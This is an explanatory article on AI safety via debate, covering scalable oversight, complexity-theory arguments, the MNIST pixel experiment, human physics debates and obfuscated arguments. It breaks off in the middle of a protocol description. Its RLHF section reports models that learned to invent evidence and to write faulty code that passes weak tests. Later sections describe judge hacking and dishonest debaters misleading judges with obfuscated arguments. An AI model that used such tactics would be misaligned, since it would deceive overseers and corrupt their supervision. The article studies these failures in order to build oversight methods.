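# AI Safety via Debate: Eliciting True Answers Through Adversarial Argument, and Selecting an Answer Versus Converging on One

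## What is AI safety via debate, and what is it for?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems answer the same question and then argue in short turns before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. They hoped that a system trained to beat an equally able opponent would end up honest, because the opponent would expose its lies.

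Debate is an approach to scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can consist of labels, rewards or critiques, but it must keep working once the models are more capable than their supervisors. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is more optimistic about improving supervision through debate than about controlling how strong models generalise from weak supervision, citing debate's theoretical properties. In an August 2026 exchange reproduced in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman systems is beyond current human institutions. Irving, now chief scientist of an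 organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

### Where human approval fails

Developers already train chat models on human approval, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. No step checks whether an output is true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

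Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF on one small model that answered questions about short stories and on another that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to check each reading answer and ten to check each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reading reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty code that still passed the simple tests its checkers tended to run.

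The evaluators had three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens, so the time limit explains much of their weakness. The programming reward also nearly built in the loophole, because it was given for passing the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because it matched their evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched one another. The experiment is best read as a small model of the real worry, which is that raters will fall short on tasks that are beyond them even with more time.

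Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, but can only recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. Debate is meant for harder tasks, where an answer looks fine until somebody points out a flaw, and where the alleged flaw may itself look convincing until somebody answers it.

### The game

The simplest version has two debaters and five rules:

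1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may pick the same answer. Many later experiments instead use assigned debate, in which the experimenter gives one side the right answer and the other a wrong one. When a debater chooses its own answer, researchers call it open debate.

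The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to look for the other's errors. It can seem perverse because it rewards persuasion, but rewarding both debaters when both are honest would require a definition of honesty that a training program could apply, and nobody has one. Two systems rewarded for agreeing could also settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

Training uses self-play, the technique that produced superhuman Go programs. One model argues both sides and learns from its wins and losses. This keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent could not refute. It also makes the task harder as the model improves. Training takes too many debates for people to judge them all, so the plan is to have people judge a sample and to train another model to predict their verdicts on the rest.

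### A holiday in Alaska or Bali

The paper's example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. A judge who hears only that cannot know whether somewhere better exists. Bob, the second, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the game could stop here, because Bob could beat any inferior proposal by naming a better place, and Alice could win only by naming the best place at the start. However, Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks.

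The debate began as a comparison of two places on everything that matters in a holiday. Two replies later, it depends on how fast a passport office works, which the judge can look up. The debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels certain, and it shouldn't, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska a moment later.

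The exchange leaves out most of what one could say about either place, such as Bali's beaches or the mildness of an Alaskan summer. Alice is not allowed to change her answer. If her second statement had been "Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments and counterarguments as a branching tree that is far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through this tree, and that path can stand in for the whole tree only if both debaters make the best available move at each turn. For example, if Bob had never heard of expedited passports, he would lose despite having chosen the better destination.

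Irving described a more technical case in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Two people who knew quantum computing debated whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, before a judge who did not know the field. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Irving explained that a debater who misstates this definition loses at once, because the opponent can point to an encyclopedia. A debater who claims that quantum computers can solve all of NP has to name an algorithm that does it. If the algorithm is bogus, the opponent can question its details and narrow the error down to some algebra that the judge, or a computer, can verify.

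Both cases depend on the 2018 paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An argument from complexity theory and a toy experiment with handwritten digits give the claim some support, but the paper treats whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

### Training a model versus running a debate

The proposal uses the debate game to train a model, though one could also use it to answer a question directly, by letting two models argue and accepting the winner's answer. After training, the model states its answer and stops after step 2, with no opponent and no judge. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes the method as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and says there is no guarantee that what the model learns will hold up in unfamiliar conditions.

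Most experiments don't train models to debate. They prompt existing models to argue and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this across nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and acknowledged that it is a proxy, because the theory promises accurate supervision only for debaters trained to convergence. Disappointing results may only mean that the models had never practised debating, and encouraging results don't rule out that long training against the same judge would uncover tricks that work on that judge, which researchers call judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) are among the few who have trained a large model through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model as the rater), they found that debate reduced exploitation of the judge in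 their runs.

### Choosing an answer and agreeing on one

A separate line of research is also called debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question independently, read one another's answers, and write revised ones, usually with three copies and two rounds. The method has no judge, and the copies work toward "a single common answer". According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), some researchers call this multi-agent deliberation, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explicitly distinguish it from debate before a judge. Multi-agent discussion is a clearer name, and "judged debate" can then refer to the contest that Irving and colleagues proposed.

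One problem from Du and colleagues shows the difference. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? Suppose three models answer 595, 560 and 225. The right answer is 595, from 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. The model that answered 560 counted the rubies correctly but also subtracted 35 from the emeralds. The model that answered 225 guessed there were 40 rubies.

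In a discussion, each model reads the other two solutions and revises its own. All three may well end up at 595. They may also all end up at 560, if that solution reads more persuasively, or at a number none of them started with. This process is convergence, in which the participants move toward a common answer, whether or not it is true.

A judged debate leaves the three answers unchanged. Each debate has two sides, so the answers are debated in pairs. The defenders of 595 and 560 agree about the diamonds and rubies and dispute only the emeralds, which the judge can check by rereading the problem and doubling 140. The winning answer is then debated against 225, and the debaters disagree about whether 35 fewer than 175 is 140 or 40. This is selection, because the process must end with one of the original three answers. A vote or a numerical score would also be selection, though a vote here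 would end in a three-way tie.

Selecting among answers fails when every candidate is wrong, but discussion can still produce the right one. Du and colleagues found cases in which all the copies began with wrong answers and converged on the correct answer. Convergence can also lose a right answer that one participant held at the start and that selection could have picked. Participants in such a discussion are told to adopt a better answer when they find one, whereas a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii forfeits the game.

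If training by debate worked perfectly, both debaters would presumably learn to open with the same true answer, which looks like convergence. But they would learn to do this from a judge's verdicts over many games rather than by deferring to each other.

Some recent work mixes adversarial debate with consensus-seeking. The benchmark *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) groups both kinds of method as multi-agent debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models exchange views before a judge rules, on the assumption that the judge will nearly always accept an answer both models agree on. If the models came to share a mistake, neither would argue against it before the judge.

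### What a debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is with the judge's accuracy when answering without help from the stronger models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The human judges were right 57.6% of the time after the debate, which is not much better than guessing between two statements. But they were right only 41.3% of the time before it, because the experiment arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

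The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenter assigns the expert the right answer half of the time and a wrong one the other half, and the judge does not know which. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one source that may not be trustworthy. It also resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

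If debate beats the judge working alone, hearing from the stronger models helps, and if it also beats consultancy, having an opponent adds something. But the comparison with consultancy can overstate the benefit of debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy. They also ran open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, to see how readily a judge would accept the model's own mistakes. Elasky and colleagues made open consultancy their main baseline so that debate could not come out ahead merely because consultants had been assigned wrong answers.

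All these tests use questions whose answers the experimenters already know, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a debate had informed the judge or fooled them. The approach comes from sandwiching, an experimental design in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts only mark the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified it by replacing the experts with the answer key of an existing test. The questions must still be hard for the judge, so experimenters artificially create a gap between the judge and the debaters. Michael and colleagues hid the story that the question was about from the judge, who began within five percentage points of even odds in 91% of their debates. Others pair strong debaters with a weaker model as judge.

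The answer key also separates these tests from the intended use of debate. Kenton and colleagues trained their model on competition-style mathematics in 2026, but kept the known answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure progress. They note that anyone who had such answers would simply train on them. They want to use debate for summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values, where it is much harder to check whether the judge was right.

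## Why should the honest side win?

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems take to solve. Irving and colleagues used it to show that a judge of modest ability, watching two perfect players debate, can correctly answer problems far harder than any the judge could solve or even check alone. Their proof is only a few lines long, but it is much harder to say how much of it carries over to real models and people.

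### What a judge can check without an opponent

The proof replaces the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve by itself form a class called P.

A problem belongs to the class NP if every correct "yes" answer has evidence that a fast program could check, even if that evidence is hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are too many groups of 300 to try them all, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. A judge who could never find such a group can therefore still supervise a system that does, just as a person can reward a robot's backflip.

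Now suppose the system claims that no group of 301 exists. Its list of 300 names doesn't prove this, and nobody knows of short evidence that would always prove such a claim. But an opponent can test it. If the claim is false, the opponent wins by naming 301 mutual friends, and the judge checks the names as before. If the opponent would always find such a group when one existed, its failure to name one is good evidence that none exists.

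The full claim is that *there exists* a group of 300 mutual friends and that, *for every* larger group, at least two members are not friends. The first debater presents the group of 300, and the second looks for a larger group of mutual friends as a counterexample. Each further reply in a debate adds another "there exists" or "for every", so longer debates can settle more complicated claims.

### A debate small enough to write out

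Take three switches, x, y and z, each set to 0 or 1, and consider this claim:

*There exists* an x such that *for every* y *there exists* a z such that at least one of x and y is 1, and y and z are different.

In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and y ≠ z. Alice argues that the claim is true and Bob that it is false. Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. The judge then looks at the three values and checks the two conditions. If both hold, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does. These are all the ways the game can go:

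| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | Winner if Alice sets z = 0 | Winner if Alice sets z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | Alice | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | Bob | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | Alice | Bob |

The claim is true because Alice can open with x = 1 and then win against either reply by setting z to the opposite of y. If she opens with x = 0 instead, Bob can answer y = 0, and she loses whatever she does next.

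The judge doesn't need the table to settle the claim. A well-played debate might run x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, and the judge only has to check that x or y is 1 and that y and z differ. This one path is enough because Bob chose y, and he would have played y = 1 if that would have beaten Alice. A random sample of outcomes would be much less informative, since only three of the eight combinations satisfy the conditions even though the claim is true.

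Alice also couldn't have proved her case by handing over a list of values at the start, as she could with the Facebook group. If she had to fix z in advance, Bob would set y to match it and win every time. Instead, she has a plan with a reply to each move Bob might make. The plan has two branches in this game, but if Bob moved 30 times it would have more than a billion, too many for anyone to read. A debate tests only one branch, and Bob has every reason to pick the weakest.

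As in the holiday debate, bad play can lead to the wrong verdict. If Alice carelessly opens with x = 0, Bob wins and the judge rejects a true claim.

### How far this goes

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. A small memory can be enough for a long computation because the computer can erase it and use it again. As the computer scientist Ryan Williams says in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time". A computer could work out who should win a debate by exploring the tree of possible moves one branch at a time, storing little more than the current path. So every problem that debate can settle is in PSPACE.

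Irving and colleagues proved the converse. By a textbook result, any problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating claim like the one about the switches, only longer, with a quick check at the end. If the judge carries out that check, optimal play gives the right answer. The number of turns must be allowed to grow with the length of the question. With a fixed number of turns, debate can solve only problems in the levels in between, which complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

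Complexity theorists suspect that PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody had proved it by May 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. If the two were equal, the judge could in principle solve all these problems alone, and the theorem would give no reason to hold a debate.

The 2018 paper's method for counting primes shows how a debate can deal with an enormous computation, and it can be illustrated with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits her three into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime among 8 and 9 and another among 10 and 11, and Bob disputes the first pair. Alice is left claiming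 that 9 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 times 3.

At each step the judge only had to check that two numbers added up to a third. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no error to point out. Doubling the range adds one more step, so about 30 steps would settle the count for all numbers up to a billion. The same halving works for a long computer simulation. Alice states the simulation's result at its halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step.

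The idea that a debate could spare its judge most of the work predates its use in AI safety. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and showed that with the right format the voter can still tell who won. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge would need to read 23 bits, 20 to locate the gate Bob disputes and three to check it.

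### What the theorem assumes, and what people would need

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". In a talk on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed what the 2018 model had left open: human judgement is noisy and expensive, real debaters have limited computing power, and the honest side ought to win even when its dishonest opponent has more computing power.

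The theorem requires the side with the right answer to play perfectly. The other side can play any way it likes, since a winning strategy beats every reply. In training, nobody knows in advance which side is right, so both have to be strong. No practical system plays perfectly, and the hope for human questions is that nearly perfect debaters will nearly always be honest. Irving and colleagues admit that their argument for this is far from solid. They take some hope from self-play's success in Go, which resembles debate because a novice who can't assess the moves can still count the final score. But they also describe how training could repeat a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose that honesty when one of them starts lying again and wins.

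Even if a winning strategy exists, a model may not learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, modelled debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to infer it from verdicts. In some cases they constructed, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a limited number of mistakes. We therefore can't conclude from the 2018 theorem that real training would succeed, though these cases don't show that it would fail. The choice of rules may help. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol in which being honest and correct is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

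The theorem assumes that the debaters have **unlimited computing power**. Bob can always find the bad half of the prime count because he can count the primes himself. Practical use depends on a weaker assumption, that a real model can find the honest side's winning replies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras found protocols in which honesty takes little more computation than solving the problem directly, although a false argument may still be too long for an honest debater to find its flaw. Lechner and colleagues doubt that raw computation is the right thing to model. They expect the advantage of advanced AI to come mostly from having learned facts that people haven't, which a theorem about computing power barely covers.

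**A reliable judge.** The theorem's judge never makes a mistake on the last small question, and for each problem the proof uses a checking program suited to that problem. Human judges have to rely on the abilities they already have. For debate to work, they must get the final question right once the debaters have narrowed the dispute down to it.

This may be possible even on subjects the judge doesn't know. In an example from the 2018 paper, two debaters argue about a proof thousands of pages long and end up disagreeing about a single inference. Both agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and it probably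 should, because much human reasoning doesn't break down into steps people can check without understanding them.

Some questions also have no single faulty step to find. Suppose the debate is about a simulation that involves a thousand coin flips, and Alice reports that all of them came up heads. Each result is plausible on its own, so Bob can't refute her by narrowing the dispute to one flip. The 2018 paper leaves open how to hold a natural debate about such simulations.

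People make mistakes that a checking program would not. For example, they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, which makes judge hacking possible. Even a few wrong verdicts could disproportionately harm training. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters make at most a fixed number of mistakes on some problems if every verdict is right, but each wrong verdict can cause several more mistakes.

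The honest side should win if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The theorem doesn't have to assume this, because if a claim is false, Bob has a winning reply to everything Alice can say, and with unlimited computing power he can find it. On human questions, it is an assumption that could be wrong. The prime count gives one reason to make it. A false total has to contain a false part, so the liar must keep defending an error while the honest side only has to trace it to its source. But an honest debater may see that an answer is wrong without being able to say where, or may find the flaw and then fail to explain it as persuasively as the liar explains it away. The complexity argument doesn't show how often either would happen with human judges.

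### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea once, on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them, and every pixel had to be part of the written digit, not the black background.

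The researchers trained the judge beforehand on images reduced to a few randomly chosen pixels of the digit, and they kept it fixed during the debates. The debaters were not trained. A search program picked each of their moves by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would rule at the end of each. Because each game had so few moves and the program could query the real judge, this came fairly close to the optimal play that the theorem requires.

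Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had an advantage in the debates, because the program tried all nine wrong digits for each image and the liar won if any of them worked.

Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to a digit at the start, just as Alice could not switch from Alaska to Hawaii. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest debater moved first with four pixels, it won 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge did with random pixels.

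The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules caused this. An honest debater could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules let debaters reveal only pixels from the digit itself.

The experiment shows that pixels chosen by two opponents can inform a weak judge better than random pixels can. It doesn't include a comparison with pixels that one debater chose alone, so it can't separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of choosing pixels well.

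The digit experiment is even weaker evidence about arguments in language. Its debaters revealed pixels, which cannot be false, whereas a sentence can be false, vague, or true but misleading. Nobody had to break a claim into parts or explain why an objection failed. A search program can run through the possible choices of six pixels, but not through the possible replies in a conversation. Debaters in language therefore have to learn to argue, and the digit experiment did not train any debaters. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík later used debate to train a classifier, but it too worked on images.

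Irving and colleagues also built a game for human players that is closer to real argument. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, so Bob needs another story to account for that. If he lies about the colour of a pixel, she can reveal it and win. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but they had tried it only informally. They also noted that success with cats and dogs would not convince anyone who doubted that debate could work for hard moral questions.

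## What if a false argument is too long to refute?

The theorem about debate assumes that the honest side has unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw in a false argument. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where it goes wrong. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they had people play both sides of debates about physics, and several theorists have since looked for debate rules that avoid it.

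### How human debaters changed the rules

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments in *Writeup*. People who understood a physics problem stood in for advanced AI systems, and someone who didn't understand it judged the debate. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts.

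The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, ask a new one in return, and keep steering the judge back to the strongest part of the case.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater gave two to four short claims in support of an answer, and the opponent objected to some of them. Debaters could concede or challenge each objection to their own claims. One challenged objection became the whole subject of the next round. The winner of the last round won the debate, so the judge had only a narrow point to settle.

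The narrower format made ambiguity more of a problem. In a debate about an iceberg with trapped air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement might not. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases and the second to defend the conclusion that water spills. The opponent had about 250 characters to explain the trick to someone who already found the physics confusing.

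Barnes and colleagues responded with **cross-examination**. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning of the statement is convenient.

One of the team's examples uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, only 7 is left, and her second count is wrong. Bob asks the saved copy of Alice whether the range includes 5, then attacks the step that her answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

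Human players can't be copied, so they had to agree to go back and replay a debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. With a language model, one can delete the later messages before asking the question. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long evidence, though the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano reported further changes in *Debate update* in December 2020, including a new way to score uncertain claims. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore switched to a scoring rule that gives debaters the highest average score when they state accurate probabilities. They also deducted a little from debaters'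 scores for choosing where the debate went next, because a dishonest debater could otherwise lead it in circles.

### A hundred steps and one mistake

These rules all assume that the honest debater can find something to attack. While playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes saw that this assumption could fail. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the water from one pipe went further. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't say why.

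Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument with so many steps that neither side can efficiently find the flawed one.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. Suppose it is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges, chosen so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any of them. For each range, she claims that it contains no factor. If all 100 claims were true, the number would be prime, but one of them is false.

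Bob knows Alice is wrong because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But to say which of her claims is false, he would have to work out roughly where a factor lies, and there is no known fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. He can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right. If he guesses right, Alice can split that range into 100 smaller ones, and his overall chance of finding the error falls to 1 in 10,000.

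Now suppose Alice has a true argument with 100 correct steps, and Bob is dishonest. He can say, as the honest Bob did, that one of the steps must be wrong but he doesn't know which. A judge who checks one random step will find it correct every time if the argument is true, and 99% of the time if one step is wrong. After checking 50 different steps of the false argument, the judge has only a 50% chance of having found the mistake. Being 90% sure of finding it takes 90 checks, so the debate saves hardly any work compared with checking all 100 steps.

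Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find the false claim is no evidence that Alice is right. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying. An expert with long experience of similar problems may sense that an argument takes the wrong approach. That is a good reason for the expert to distrust the argument, but it's hard to turn into a case that would persuade a judge.

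They also gave a general recipe for defending a false answer. The debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, the answer follows. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. Defending each claim in the same way produces four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

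Honest arguments looked similar to false ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Where the claims ended, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most a few percentage points, such as nearly 100% versus 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

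The evidence comes from a small group who built the arguments themselves, mostly about physics, and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It shows that people can construct such arguments when they try, but not how often a model trained by debate would learn to do the same. A model might also be better or worse than people at finding the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if its conclusion were false. This is possible if the argument is short enough to check, or so robust that only many mistakes could make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either sort. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to design protocols that use these two conditions as fully as possible.

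### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose arguments that are short enough to write down. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step. If it is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

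If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time of order T log T, only slightly more than solving it without a debate. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

Alice's argument about the 617-digit number fails here because a person can't directly judge whether an enormous range of numbers contains a factor. She would have to write out the divisions that rule out each possible factor, and she would never finish. But if she can write out an argument in full, Bob can check every step in about the time she took to write it.

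People often disagree about a single step, so the paper also has a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a person would say it has such a flaw. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the review treats the study as flawed, with the probability Alice stated, so neither debater can control the result alone. If Alice says three quarters and Bob thinks this is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

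This version, like the later protocols, requires that small errors in the individual judgements have only a small effect on the result. An average of many people's yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements required increases with K², where K measures how much such errors can grow. The theorem describes this growth and isn't a guide to how many judgements would be needed in practice. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million answers after Bob stopped the debate.

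The more serious drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post on the same work, discusses what happens if a model has learned shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person would take another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. If Alice instead writes down her own 1,000 steps and explains only the one that Bob disputes, the total falls to 2,000, but she can then include a false step that neither debater knows how to judge, and Bob again has to guess.

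The post explores a possible remedy in which Bob multiplies two primes himself and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she claims to know that it doesn't, he can prove her wrong by producing the factor. This works only if Bob can create questions that look just like the ones in the debate and whose answers he knows. He can't do this for some problems built on cryptographic functions, because finding even one question together with its answer is too hard. Alice might also say that she doesn't know the answer to Bob's question, and he would then have to show that it was as hard as the questions she claims to have answered.

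The judge may need to read very little of a debate, so the amount of reading isn't the difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define **Debate Query Complexity** as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For problems that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only like log n, where n is the length of the question. Any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question requires at least order log n bits, so the judge can't do much better. Raising this lower limit even slightly would be notable, because a proof that some problem in P requires log n + 6 bits would also give new lower limits on the size of the circuits that solve such problems.

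However, this measure counts only what the judge inspects. A debater might need an impossibly long search to find the few bits worth showing, as happens with an obfuscated argument.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In the debates so far, Bob has to say where Alice went wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask him only to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They play as follows:

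1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the original claim is true. Alice earns a small initial reward that depends on how well his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and she divides the claim into subclaims.
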